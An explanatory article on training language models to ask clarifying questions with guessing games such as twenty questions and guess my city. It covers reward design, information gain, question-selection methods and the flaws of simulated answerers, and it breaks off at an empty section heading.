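# Information-seeking games for training language models to ask clarifying questions

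## Why guessing games are used to teach models to ask first

Information-seeking games are guessing games in which one player knows a hidden target and the other has to find it by asking questions. Twenty questions is the best-known example. Researchers use these games to train large language models to ask for missing information before they answer. People often send underspecified requests, which lack information needed to determine the right response, and models tend to make an assumption and answer immediately instead of asking.

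Suppose a user types "find me a flight to San Jose on the 12th". There is a San Jose in California and another in Costa Rica. An assistant that assumes California may return flights to the wrong country, and the user has to notice the mistake and start again. But if the user mentioned a hotel in Costa Rica two messages earlier, asking "Which San Jose?" wastes a turn. When the two cities are equally likely, asking first raises the chance of a correct answer from 50% to nearly 100%. When the earlier messages make Costa Rica 95% likely, asking can add at most five percentage points, which may not be worth the user's patience.

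### Why training favours an immediate answer

A language model first learns to predict text, mostly from the web. Developers then apply supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate example conversations. They usually follow this with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own replies, each reply receives a numerical score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The result is a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next word given the conversation so far.

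For chat assistants, the reward mostly comes from human preferences. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2023) point out in *LMRL Gym*, a collection of games for testing training methods, that much of the work on training with these preferences treats conversation as a single step, with one reply and one score. A rater might compare two replies to the San Jose request, one that lists six flights with prices and one that asks which city the user means. The rater never sees the next turn, so the question gets no credit for the better list it would have made possible.

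The usual objective of reinforcement learning shows what is missing:

$$J=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{\,t-1}r_t\right]$$

An episode is one complete conversation or game, T is its number of steps, and r_t is the reward at step t. The discount factor γ, which ranges from 0 to 1, makes later rewards count for less when it is below 1, and E is the average over many episodes. Suppose each step is one reply, a correct list of flights has a reward of 1, and the user is equally likely to mean either of two cities. With T = 1, guessing the city gives an average reward of 0.5, and asking gives 0. With T = 2 and γ = 1, asking first gives 0 and then 1, so it is better than guessing.

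This explanation is an inference from how the reward works, and other causes may contribute, such as example conversations with few questions. The behaviour itself appears in real logs. *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis by Shaikh and colleagues in which humans were 15 times more likely than language models to ask follow-up questions.

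### What early answers cost

Laban's team also measured how well models perform when a request arrives in pieces. They took about 600 instructions from existing tests of programming, database queries, software commands, arithmetic, table captions and document summaries, and split each one into short messages. One arithmetic problem concerns Jay, who makes 20 snowballs an hour, loses two to melting every 15 minutes, and wants 60. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then gives the numbers in later messages. A model that answers once it has the rate and the target will get three hours. The right answer is five, because melting removes eight snowballs an hour.

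Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, played the user. It revealed at most one piece per turn and chose the piece that best fitted the conversation, so it would answer a question about melting with the melting rate. The model under test received no warning that the request was incomplete. It could attempt an answer at every turn, and only its best attempt counted.

Laban and colleagues ran each of 15 models on every instruction ten times, for more than 200,000 simulated conversations. Every model did worse on every task when the request came in pieces, and models lost an average of 39% of their original score. GPT-4.1, for instance, fell from 93.0 to 46.0 out of 100 on database queries. When the same pieces arrived together in one message, models kept 95.1% of their original performance, so the rewording did not cause the drop.

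The models mainly became less consistent. The team defined a model's aptitude on an instruction as its 90th-percentile score over the ten runs, and its unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Splitting the request lowered aptitude by 16% on average and raised unreliability by 112%, leaving a good run and a bad run on the same instruction about 50 points apart. The models could still solve many of these problems, but their success depended heavily on how the conversation happened to unfold.

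One likely reason is that models answer prematurely, before they have enough information to determine the answer. On the programming and arithmetic tasks, conversations in which the model first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the turns scored 30.9 on average, while those in which it waited until the last fifth scored 64.4. (On the other four tasks, models mostly attempted an answer straight away, so early and late attempts couldn't be compared.) After a wrong attempt, models relied on it and patched it, and their answers grew longer. The gap in scores probably overstates the benefit of waiting, though. Each conversation ended as soon as an answer was correct, so a successful first attempt may have counted as late only because it ended the conversation. Models may also wait more readily on some problems than on others.

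Simple remedies did little. Telling the model in advance that the request would probably be incomplete improved performance by about 1%. Unreliability was still around 30 points without the deliberate randomness in the models' word choice. The two models in the test that reason at length before replying, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much performance as the rest. Their replies were a third longer on average, and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions.

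Newer models have narrowed the gap somewhat. Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward, and the average loss fell from 39% to 33%, according to The Decoder's early 2026 news report *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. Some of these models lost only 10 to 20% on Python programming. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) covers a harder case, in which the user also revises the request along the way. It reports losses of up to roughly 30%, with the largest for DeepSeek V3.2 on database queries. Neither result shows how models released since then behave.

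Researchers differ on the cause. Laban and colleagues describe the problem as unreliability in the models. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that the models have the ability they need and that the breakdown occurs in the interaction, because the model misreads what the user wants. Either way, training can change the behaviour. *Found in Conversation* (2026) describes a method that teaches a model to wait until the request is complete before answering. The method raised the score of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, from 44.7% to 71.7% on the split tasks.

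That large gain from waiting alone depends on how the test works. The simulated user reveals another piece of the instruction at each turn, whether or not the model asks, and has always revealed all of it by the end. But in a study cited by Laban and colleagues, Chang and colleagues had real people convey complete instructions through a chat window, and they revealed the whole instruction only 34% of the time. A model that only waits would never receive the rest, so it has to learn to ask.

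### Twenty questions and guess my city

Guessing games are hard to win without asking questions. In twenty questions, one player, the answerer, thinks of an object. The other, the guesser, asks yes-or-no questions and wins by naming the object within twenty of them. In training, the guesser is the language model, and the answerer is usually another program. A guesser that names an object on its first turn nearly always loses and so misses the reward for winning.

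In a sample game from *LMRL Gym*, the guesser asks whether the object is an animal (no), whether it is inanimate (yes) and whether it is found outside (yes). It then asks whether the object is a river, and wins. The last guess was lucky, since the first three answers leave thousands of possible outdoor things. A single win is therefore weak evidence of good questioning, but the luck averages out over many games.

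Guess my city also allows open questions. The guesser has to work out which city the answerer comes from. In the sample game of Abdulhai and colleagues, the guesser first asks about a favourite traditional dish from the answerer's home town. The answer is nasi goreng, a fried rice dish, which points strongly to Indonesia. The guesser then asks whether the city is near water, learns that it is on the coast, and correctly names Jakarta. No single yes-or-no question could reliably have narrowed down the possible cities as much as the question about food did.

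In both games the guesser has to act without seeing the fact that decides the outcome, a condition reinforcement learning researchers call partial observability. It has only the questions and answers so far, and must use them to work out the candidate set, the possible targets still consistent with the answers. An assistant given an unclear request is in much the same position.

| In the game | In a user's request |
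|---|---|
| Hidden target | What the user wants |
| Answerer | The user |
| Candidate set | Readings of the request that still fit the conversation |
| Question | Clarifying question |
| Naming the target | Giving the answer or carrying out the task |
| Win or loss | Whether the result is what the user wanted |

Guessing games only partly resemble real requests. A game has exactly one correct target, but someone who asks for a birthday poem would be happy with many different poems, and someone who asks where to go on holiday may have no hidden preference for a question to uncover. This difference affects the reward, because a program can automatically check a guess such as "Jakarta" but can't check a holiday plan in the same way.

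Games also always require questions. The guesser starts with almost no information, while a user's first message often contains everything the assistant needs. A model trained only on games never sees an episode where it should answer right away, so it could learn to ask "Which San Jose?" even when the hotel booking already shows which one. Many games give a small penalty for each question, which discourages asking too many, but a sensible guesser will still ask several.

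### From picture games to language models

Twenty questions has been a parlour game since the 19th century, and electronic versions date from 1988. Training neural networks to play such games in ordinary language became popular with *GuessWhat?!* (de Vries, Strub and colleagues, 2017). In this game, both players see a photograph, and the questioner must find out which object in it the other player has been assigned. The dataset contains about 150,000 games between people, who asked an average of 5.2 questions per game and succeeded in 84.6% of games. In *End-to-end optimization of goal-driven and visually grounded dialogue systems*, Strub, de Vries and colleagues (2017) first trained a network to imitate the human questions. They argued that imitation misses the planning in a dialogue because it doesn't reward a sequence of questions for finding the object. They then used reinforcement learning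 on the outcome of the game, which improved task completion by 10% over the imitating network.

Two systems from 2018 learned to choose questions from a fixed list instead of writing them. In *Learning-to-Ask*, Chen, Lou and colleagues (2018) gave their program 500 questions about 500 well-known people and fictional characters. It won 85% of its games against simulated players, compared with 52% for a hand-built rule that picked the question with the most uncertain answer. With 10,440 possible targets and 1,819 questions, the program's win rate fell to 62% and the rule's to 29%. In *Playing 20 Question Game with Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2018) used 1,000 famous people and 500 questions, and also tested their program with real users. It won 94% of its games in simulation and 75.9% against people, who sometimes gave wrong answers. An older engineered system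 won 71.3% against people. A program that chooses from a fixed list can't ask about San Jose unless someone has already written a question about it.

Language models removed that limit. The *GuessWhat?!* networks could already compose questions word by word, but they had learned to do so from games about photographs. A model pretrained on web text can use general knowledge of dishes, coastlines and cities to compose questions that no one wrote beforehand. Abdulhai and colleagues applied twenty questions and guess my city to such models in 2023, using versions of GPT-2, a small model even then. They complained that even the best language models at the time rarely asked clarifying questions.

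## How to measure whether a question is a good one

Because a win can be luck, researchers judge the questions themselves by how much each answer reduces the uncertainty about the target. They call this reduction information gain and measure it in bits. A yes-or-no answer gives one bit when both answers were equally likely.

### Entropy and information gain

The guesser's belief gives each possible target i a probability p_i. The entropy of the belief measures how uncertain it is:

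$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$$

With N equally likely targets, the guesser's uncertainty, measured as entropy, is log₂ N bits. It is 4 bits for 16 equally likely animals and 0 bits once the guesser is sure of the animal.

The information gain of an answer is the entropy before it minus the entropy after it. The guesser has to choose its question before it hears the answer, so it averages over the possible answers. This gives the expected information gain of a question x:

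$$\mathrm{EIG}(x)=H(\theta)-\sum_y p(y\mid x)\,H(\theta\mid x,y)$$

Here θ is the target, y is an answer, and H(θ | x, y) is the entropy that remains after that answer. Suppose 8 of the 16 animals are mammals and 4 are birds. A yes to "Is it a bird?" leaves 4 animals and gains 2 bits, while a no leaves 12 and gains 0.42 bits. A yes comes up a quarter of the time, so the expected gain is 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 0.42, or about 0.81 bits.

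| Question | Animals left after yes / no | Gain from yes | Gain from no | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it a mammal? | 8 / 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Is it a bird? | 4 / 12 | 2 | 0.42 | 0.81 |
| Is it an otter? | 1 / 15 | 4 | 0.09 | 0.34 |

Naming the otter brings the largest gain when it succeeds, but it fails 15 times out of 16.

When the target completely determines the answer, the expected gain of a yes-or-no question can be calculated directly from p, the probability of a yes. It equals the entropy of the answer, −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p). This is highest at p = 0.5, where it reaches 1 bit, the maximum expected gain for any yes-or-no question, although an unlikely answer can provide more.

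### Why twenty questions rarely separate a million targets

Twenty yes-or-no questions can separate at most 2²⁰ (1,048,576) targets, or half that many if naming the target uses up the last question. Reaching that limit requires every question to halve the probability exactly, every answer to be right, and the guesser to know all the possible targets, and actual games fall short on all three.

Wrong answers reduce the information a question can yield. *Uncertainty of Thoughts* (Hu, Liu et al., 2024) used GPT-4 as the answerer, and a human check of a sample found that 93.7% of its replies in games of twenty questions were accurate. If errors occur at random at that rate, each answer carries at most 0.66 bits. Twenty answers then carry at most about 13 bits, enough to distinguish roughly 9,500 targets, compared with about a million if every answer were correct. The chance that all twenty answers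 are right is only 27%, so a guesser that permanently rules out every target that conflicts with an answer will often rule out the right one.

Unequal probabilities change which question is best. Suppose a dog is one of the 16 animals and has half the probability, while the other 15 share the rest equally. The total uncertainty falls from 4 bits to 2.95. A question that divides the animals 8/8 then has an expected gain of only 0.84 bits, because one answer is much more likely than the other. "Is it a dog?" has an expected gain of 1 bit. A guesser that always splits the list into equal numbers of animals would therefore get less than 20 bits from its twenty questions.

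Often the guesser has no list of candidates and must come up with its own. Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, asked a language model 200 times for a random famous person who fitted the answers so far. Most of the replies were one of a few names, including Vincent van Gogh. A question that splits those few names evenly may barely divide the full set of people the answerer could have in mind.

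### Information that would change the answer

Information gain counts every bit about the target as equally useful. In the San Jose flight example, if the user is equally likely to want either city and equally likely to want a window or an aisle seat, "Which San Jose?" and "Window or aisle?" each provide 1 bit. But if the assistant only has to list flights, only the first question makes a correct list more likely.

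Decision theory has a separate measure for this, the value of information:

$$V(x)=\sum_y p(y\mid x)\,\max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a,\theta)\mid x,y]\;-\;\max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a,\theta)]$$

Here a is an action the assistant could take, such as sending a particular list, and U is how good the result would be. A question has value only if at least one possible answer would change which action is best, and it is worth asking only if that value outweighs the time and patience it takes.

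The two measures can disagree even within a guessing game. Suppose the guesser has one question left and then one guess. All three questions about the 16 animals are equally good, because each raises the chance of winning from 1 in 16 to 2 in 16. The mammal question leaves 8 animals, so the guess is right 1 time in 8. The otter question identifies the animal 1 time in 16 and otherwise leaves 15 to guess from, which also gives a 2 in 16 chance overall. The mammal question's even split is better only if more questions follow.

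Defining the target as whatever affects the result can bring the measures closer together. For a programming request, Choudhury and colleagues suggest measuring uncertainty about the program's output instead of its text, because many different programs do the same thing. A question about which kind of loop to use could then score zero, even though the answer would remove a lot of uncertainty about the text.

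### Estimating the gain of a free-form question

With 16 listed animals, the guesser can count how many would get a yes. When the target is open-ended and the question is in ordinary language, it has to estimate that share. It uses a language model to generate a sample of candidates that fit the answers so far. For each candidate, the model predicts how the answerer would reply to the proposed question. If the model predicts a yes for 6 of 15 candidates, p is 0.4 and the estimated gain is 0.97 bits. The guesser repeats this for several proposed questions and asks the one with the highest estimated gain.

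This count assumes that every candidate has a definite answer. "Does this person prefer thrash metal to death metal?" shows the problem. The model has no idea what most celebrities would answer, so yes and no look about equally likely and the question appears to be excellent. Knowing who the person is would barely help predict the answer, though, so the answer reveals almost nothing about who it is. Choudhury and colleagues handle this with an equivalent form of the expected gain:

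$$\mathrm{EIG}(x)=H(y\mid x)-\sum_\theta p(\theta)\,H(y\mid\theta,x)$$

The first term is the uncertainty about the answer now. The second is the uncertainty that would remain, on average, if the guesser knew the target. In their illustration, the guesser already knows that the person is a man born in the 20th century:

| Question | Uncertainty about the answer | Uncertainty if the target were known | Expected gain |
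|---|---|---|---|
| Born in the 19th century? | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |
| An artist? | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| European? | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.80 |
| Thrash metal over death metal? | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.01 |

This form is also easier to compute. A yes-or-no question has two answers, and a language model can give a usable probability for each. Its probabilities over all the people it could name are much less reliable.

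### Choosing questions without training

Developers can use information gain as a training reward, or they can calculate it during the game without changing the model. Uncertainty of Thoughts takes the second approach by looking ahead. The model proposes three questions, splits the candidates for each one by whether the answer would be yes or no, and proposes three more questions for each group, until the tree is three questions deep. The program scores every question in the tree, adds the scores along each path, and averages the totals to score each first question, weighting each answer by its probability.

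The score is a sharpened version of the gain:

$$R=\frac{-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)}{1+|2p-1|/\lambda}$$

With the chosen setting of λ = 0.4, the mammal question still scores 1, but the bird question falls from 0.81 to 0.36 and the otter question from 0.34 to 0.11. The sharpening made little difference in a test with GPT-3.5. It raised the success rate from 41.4% to 44.2% on one set of targets and left it at 51.7% on another.

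The method raised success by an average of 38.1% relative to plain prompting, in which the model just asks its next question. This average covers five models and five sets of problems, including twenty questions, medical diagnosis and troubleshooting. For twenty questions with GPT-4, Hu and colleagues report that success on 111 common targets rose from 50.5% to 71.2% when the model could see the list of targets, and from 48.6% to 55.3% when it could not. On a set of 1,854 everyday objects, success rose from 30.5% to 37.5% with the list and from 16.5% to 28.0% without it. The calculation helps with or without the list, but much of the difficulty lies in knowing what the candidates are.

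Uncertainty of Thoughts also assumes that every answer rules candidates in or out completely, although its paper notes that a patient without a fever could still have COVID-19.

BED-LLM looks only one question ahead but chooses its candidates more carefully. It tries to collect at least 15 distinct candidates and has the model check each one against every earlier answer. It drops a candidate if, assuming that candidate is correct, the model assigns a probability below 0.2 to any of the answers received. The program gives the remaining candidates equal weight and scores up to 15 proposed questions using the full formula above. When only one candidate is left, the program names that candidate.

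Choudhury and colleagues tested the method on 100 animals, 100 celebrities and 100 miscellaneous things, without showing the guesser any of the lists. Across six models, the success rate was on average 37.4 percentage points higher than with plain prompting. These are the results for GPT-4o:

| Way of choosing the question | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompting | 45% | 45% | 34% |
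| Prompting to reason first | 62% | 63% | 49% |
| Most even split of the candidates | 83% | 63% | 40% |
| BED-LLM | 93% | 86% | 64% |

When GPT-4o's candidates were not checked, its success rate on animals fell to 25%, well below its rate with plain prompting. In one example, GPT-4o-mini proposed Angela Davis and Rosa Parks after an answer had established that the person was male. Without the second term of the formula, GPT-4o found 64% of the celebrities instead of 86%.

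In these games the answerer was another copy of the same model, so it probably agreed with the guesser's predictions more often than a person would, but the advantage persisted when a different model answered. The method is also slow. With Qwen2.5-72B, 100 animal games took about two and a half hours, compared with 26 minutes for plain prompting. One reason to try training is that a model that had learned to ask such questions directly would avoid most of that extra work.

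### Planning for the hardest target

Expected information gain is an average, so a guesser that maximises it can still need many questions to find a few of the targets. In *Game of Thought*, Cui, Ling and Ng (2026) assume that an opponent who knows the guesser's strategy picks the target that will take longest to find. The guesser tries to minimise the expected number of questions needed to find that target.

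The guesser's best strategy usually involves randomness. Suppose there are three targets and three questions, and each question singles out a different target. If the guesser always starts with the same question, it needs two questions to find either of the other targets, so the opponent picks one of those. If it chooses its first question at random, it needs one question a third of the time and two otherwise, an average of 1.67 questions whichever target the opponent picks.

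The guesser doesn't need luck if it can ask about any group of targets. Cui and colleagues prove that repeated halving then finds any of 2ᵏ targets in exactly k questions, and that no strategy has a better worst case. Natural questions seldom split a list exactly in half. When instructed to split the targets evenly, GPT-4.1 sometimes asked whether the name began with a letter from A to M, which someone trying to describe an unknown fault in a car couldn't answer.

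The method builds the same kind of three-step tree as Uncertainty of Thoughts, then calculates how often to ask each proposed question against the imagined opponent. With GPT-4.1, natural questions and a list of 128 targets, it needed 11.8 questions for the hardest target, compared with 13 for Uncertainty of Thoughts and 16.2 for plain prompting. Perfect halving would need 7. On 100 diseases, the three methods needed 12.2, 13 and 16.8 questions, in the same order. The method saves only about one question over Uncertainty of Thoughts, and its figures are averages over ten plays, so a single game can take longer.

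The difference grows when some targets matter more than others. In another test, Cui and colleagues gave each disease a severity from 1 to 10 and used the number of questions multiplied by the severity as the score. The worst score with GPT-4.1 was 78.3 for their method, 110.0 for Uncertainty of Thoughts and 116.0 for plain prompting. Uncertainty of Thoughts ignores severity when it scores a question, so it may split a long list of minor illnesses before it checks for a dangerous one.

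These experiments avoided wrong answers by using the guesser's predictions as the replies. When the team tried to reproduce the earlier results with a separate answerer, its mistakes often eliminated the true target and forced the game to restart.

### What step-by-step reasoning changes

Information gain can also be used to test models that choose their own questions. *Do Reasoning Models Ask Better Questions?* (Pedrozo, Soares and de Oliveira, 2026) used it to compare small open models in a yes-or-no version of the game guess my city. The targets were the world's 40 most populous cities, so each game started with 5.32 bits of uncertainty. Each model played three games per city, with a limit of 30 turns per game.

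One copy of Qwen3-8B answered the questions, and another removed the cities that each answer ruled out. The gain from each question was the actual fall in log₂ N, not the expected fall, where N is the number of remaining cities. The guesser could see the remaining cities in half of the conditions and only the conversation in the other half. Some models wrote out their reasoning before each question.

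| Guesser | Reasoning | Wins, list shown | Bits per turn, list shown | Wins, list hidden | Bits per turn, list hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | no | 100% | 0.64 | 81% | 0.35 |
| Llama-3.1-8B trained on language games | no | 100% | 0.63 | 78% | 0.40 |
| Qwen3-8B | no | 77% | 0.42 | 8% | 0.17 |
| Qwen3-8B | yes | 100% | 0.65 | 94% | 0.41 |
| Qwen3-30B | no | 100% | 0.70 | 10% | 0.14 |
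| Qwen3-30B | yes | 100% | 0.78 | 93% | 0.42 |

Reasoning helped most when the list was hidden, cutting Qwen3-8B's average game from 29.6 turns to 15.8. With the list in view, Qwen3-30B needed 7.1 turns with reasoning and 8.0 without, compared with about six for perfect halving. The two Qwen3-30B entries are separately trained versions of the model, so reasoning may not account for the whole difference. Written reasoning isn't necessary for a good result, since Llama-3.1-8B won 81% of its games without it. Previous training on language games made little difference to Llama.

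The low score of Qwen3-8B without reasoning is partly misleading, because many of its later turns had little left to gain and pulled down the average per turn. Over a whole game, its questions gained 4.95 of the 5.32 bits needed to identify the city. But a high total gain doesn't guarantee that the guesser can identify the city, and the model won only 8% of the time. It may have failed to use the answers it received. It also didn't have the list of 40 possible cities, so answers that left only one city on that list could still have fit many others.

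Pedrozo and colleagues also extracted the questions that the reasoning models had considered before choosing one. They defined the best question as the one that would have gained the most information given the actual city, which was unknown to the guesser. With the list hidden, Qwen3-8B considered 9.7 questions per turn and chose the best 19% of the time, while Qwen3-30B considered 7.6 and chose the best 25% of the time. With the list shown, the best questions gained 1.1 to 1.4 bits on average, above the 1 bit that a yes-or-no question can at most be expected to gain. Some were guesses that would have been lucky, so the models' choices were probably better than those percentages suggest.

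## The games and the simulated answerer

A guesser needs thousands of games to learn from, far more than people could reasonably play with it, so researchers use a program as the answerer. But in learning to win, the guesser adapts to that particular program, including its mistakes.

### The parts of a training game

A training game needs a list of targets, an answerer that is given the current target, and a judge that detects a win. In *Training a Generally Curious Agent*, Tajwar, Jiang and colleagues (2025) built ten games for a training method called PAPRIKA. In one episode of their version of twenty questions, a program picks "gloves" from the list and gives it to the answerer, GPT-4o-mini. The guesser is told only that the target is an item of clothing. At each turn the guesser writes a question, and the answerer replies "yes", "no" or "goal reached". The episode ends when the guesser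 guesses "gloves" or has used 20 turns.

Small differences in setup can change how hard the game is. The hint about clothing saves the guesser several questions. In *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026) tell their guesser only that the target is a common English noun. The two teams' success rates therefore aren't comparable, even though both call the game twenty questions.

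The judge can be a fixed rule, a separate model or the answerer itself. Auzina's team uses Qwen3-14B as both answerer and judge. The model outputs "yes" or "no" for a proper question, "invalid" or "repeated" for a bad one, and "finished" when the guesser has won.

### How LMRL-Gym generated 100,000 games

LMRL-Gym includes a large set of recorded games, so researchers can compare training methods without generating their own. For twenty questions, Abdulhai and colleagues produced these games in four steps:

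1. They listed 158 objects and animals from 17 categories.
2. GPT-3.5 played both the guesser and the answerer in 1,000 games.
3. They trained two small models on these games, one to imitate the guesser and one to imitate the answerer.
4. The two small models played 100,000 games with each other.

GPT-3.5, as the answerer, had instructions to go by the most typical situation if both yes and no could be right. After 19 questions, the guesser had to complete a sentence beginning "Is the object", which forced it to name something. Guess My City followed a similar process with 100 of the world's most populous cities, and the answerer was told not to reveal the city or its country.

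The 2023 version of the paper is inconsistent about the small models. Its main text names GPT-2 medium, which has about 350 million parameters, but an appendix names FLAN-T5-XL, which is about eight times as large.

The small guesser won 31% of its games of twenty questions and 53% of its games of guess my city. Every target has at least one winning game to learn from, and a training method can also use the losses by comparing them with the wins.

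The small answerer then plays against the guessers that researchers train. It learned by imitating GPT-3.5, so it may repeat GPT-3.5's mistakes and add its own. It may also favour models related to GPT-3.5. GPT-4, with only a few example games in its prompt, beat every trained guesser in both games, and Abdulhai and colleagues suspect this is because GPT-3.5 helped create the data. They also warn that the simulated players may behave very differently from people.

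LMRL-Gym uses a grammar rule to decide whether the guesser has won twenty questions. A program labels each word's part of speech, and the guesser wins only if the target is the only noun in the question and comes at the end. If the target is a river, "Is it a river?" wins but "Is it a lake or a river?" doesn't. The rule may reject a correct guess with unusual wording, but it stops the guesser from winning by listing several objects in one question.

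### Games with a model or a program as the answerer

Tajwar and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the answerer in four of their ten games and ordinary programs in the other six:

| Game | Answerer | Turn limit | Training cases | Test cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty questions | GPT-4o-mini | 20 | 1,499 | 367 |
| Guess my city | GPT-4o-mini | 20 | 500 | 185 |
| Customer service | GPT-4o-mini | 20 | 628 | 200 |
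| Murder mystery | GPT-4o-mini | 20 | 203 | 50 |
| Wordle | program | 6 | 1,515 | 800 |
| Mastermind | program | 12 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Battleship | program | 20 | 1,000 | 200 |
| Minesweeper | program | 20 | 1,000 | 200 |
| Finding the rule behind a pattern | program | 6 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Finding the best of several buttons | program | 21 | 81 | 1 |

A language model can answer questions that no one anticipated. In one customer service game, it plays a customer whose refrigerator is beeping and not cooling properly, and the guesser has to discover that the door is slightly open. In one murder mystery, a curator has died in a Tokyo museum, and the killer is a janitor whom the opening description mentions only as a witness. Games like these can teach a model to phrase questions, interpret open answers and apply general knowledge, which it needs to do with real users.

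But the simulated customer knows the solution, so it can confirm a correct diagnosis that a real customer couldn't. Auzina and colleagues used a version of this game in which a car vibrates because of a worn engine mount. One guesser asked about the oil, spark plug wires, air filter, fuel filter, alternator, transmission fluid and suspension. It then won by asking whether the engine mounts were worn, which few drivers could have answered. A guesser can do well by working through a list of possible faults, even if its questions would be little use to someone who can only describe what the car is doing.

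Programs give exact answers, but only to moves in a fixed format. In Mastermind, the guesser must find a four-digit code. If the code is 1706 and the guess is 1608, the program reports two digits in the right place and one correct digit in the wrong place. The program can also find the exact candidate set by checking all 10,000 codes against the replies so far. A guess has 14 possible replies, so its expected information gain is at most 3.8 bits, compared with 1 bit for a yes-or-no question.

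Tajwar and colleagues found that models like GPT-4o-mini couldn't give accurate feedback in Wordle, where the guesser looks for a five-letter word and learns which letters of each guess are right. A likely reason is that language models process text in chunks that often contain several letters, which makes it hard to compare words letter by letter. A program can do this easily, but its feedback can still be misleading. In one example, where the target is "toast" and the guess is "boost", the program reports that the first "o" is in the correct place and the second is in the word but in a different place. The official game would mark the second "o" as absent because "toast" has only one.

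The other programs set different kinds of problem. In Battleship, three ships cover 11 squares of a grid and the guesser has 20 shots, so it can miss at most nine times. It has to search widely at first, then focus on the squares around a hit. In Minesweeper, uncovering a mine loses the game, so a hasty conclusion does more harm than a wasted turn. In the button game, each button gives a reward with its own hidden probability, so the guesser has to press the same one several times before it can trust the results. None of the other five programs gives random answers. Answers in the murder mystery game can also be unreliable, because the instructions allow characters to mislead the guesser.

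These games can teach a model how to track evidence and plan its next move, but not how to ask a person for something. The guesser writes out its reasoning before each move in the six games with programs but not in the other four, so the two groups also train different habits.

Some games combine free conversation with exact checks. *Playpen* (2025), a collection of dialogue games for training, includes Taboo, in which one player describes a concept without using certain words and the other tries to guess it. A program checks for forbidden words and correct guesses.

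Training may teach a model to gather less information, even when the game allows it to gather more. *How to turn a game into an RL environment*, a 2026 article, describes a game in which the player looks around a place and guesses where in the world it is. The team trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on this game. When tested on places it hadn't seen in training, the trained model looked around less than before, answered in one turn, and was more accurate. The first view may often have contained enough clues that looking further would have added little.

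### Why training and test targets should differ

If a guesser is trained and tested on the same targets, its score can overstate how well it asks questions. Auzina and colleagues criticise two earlier studies for training on only 157 words with no separate words for testing. Eight perfectly chosen yes-or-no questions can separate 157 words, while a list of 5,000 would need 13. A guesser that has played every word many times may also learn that only two or three of them are musical instruments and try those first. That would help it win games but not find a word it had never played. Auzina's team did not measure how much this inflated the earlier scores.

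They built a larger list for their own work. Starting with the 10,000 most common English nouns in a large collection of text, they used a language model to remove unsuitable words. Gemini 2.0 Flash then played 32 games with each remaining word, and they dropped the words it never found. This left 4,678, from which they took four separate sets:

| Purpose | Words |
|---|---|
| Example games for the guesser to imitate | 341 |
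| Reinforcement learning | 1,000 |
| Checking progress during development | 198 |
| Final test | 433 |

An appendix to the paper gives 238 and 487 for the last two sets. For reinforcement learning, the team chose words that were neither too easy nor too hard for the guesser at that stage. If the guesser always won or always lost with a word, its games would differ too little for it to learn much from them.

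Tajwar and colleagues also used different topics for training and testing. None of these topics appear in LMRL-Gym's list, so they used that list as an additional test, and the trained model improved on it too.

Testing on words that weren't used in training prevents a guesser from scoring well just by memorising the targets. It doesn't measure whether the guesser can find words that Gemini never found, because the test set excludes them. The test also usually keeps the same answerer, judge and rules as training, so a habit that exploits any of these will raise the test score too.

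### Contradictions and accidental hints

A guesser can only narrow down the candidates if the answers are consistent. In another game about the vibrating car, a guesser spent most of its turns asking about the make and model. The answerer first gave the make as Honda, but when the guesser suggested a Honda Civic, it answered that the car was a Toyota Corolla. It then changed its answer to a Honda again, a Toyota Camry, a Honda Accord, a Honda CR-V and finally back to a Camry, and the guesser ran out of turns.

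The answerer's description of the problem did not include the car's make, so the model had to invent one. The published prompt includes the problem, the solution and the latest question, but not earlier answers, which may explain why the make kept changing. The make was irrelevant to the solution, so the guesser was asking poor questions anyway. But if answers often contradict each other, a guesser is less likely to learn to use them. Real users also make mistakes, but rarely about facts as basic as the make of their car.

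A larger model doesn't necessarily solve this. The answerer in the car game was Qwen3-235B, and it made mistakes similar to those of the much smaller Qwen3-14B, which Auzina's team used for twenty questions and guess my city. In one game where the target was Ujjain, a city in central India, the smaller model denied that the city was in India, then said on the next turn that it was in central India.

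Some wrong answers come from confused questions. In two games the target was "honeycrisp", an apple variety. One guesser asked whether it was a red apple like a Granny Smith or a Fuji, and the answerer said yes. The other asked whether it was a red apple such as a Granny Smith, Gala or Red Delicious, and the answerer said no. Granny Smiths are green, so it isn't clear whether the answerer should have relied on the colour or the examples.

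Answers can also contain too much information. In guess my city, the answerer is told to be as informative as possible without naming the city or country. In another game about Ujjain, the guesser asked whether the city was in the state of Karnataka. The answerer said no, then added that the city was associated with the Mahakaleshwar temple, which is in Ujjain. The guesser named Ujjain on its next turn. Most users would not volunteer such a decisive detail when asked about something else, and a guesser that often receives such hints has less need to ask good questions.

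Murder mysteries have a further problem. The answerer makes up parts of the story as it goes along, so the guesser can sometimes create its own evidence, which it could never do in Mastermind. In one game, the guesser wrote that the victim's journal mentioned a rival trader named Kazi. The scenario had no such person, but the answerer accepted the claim and described the ink the name was written in. In another game, the guesser kept repeating nearly the same paragraph, and the answerer eventually copied much of it into its reply.

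### Wins that shouldn't count

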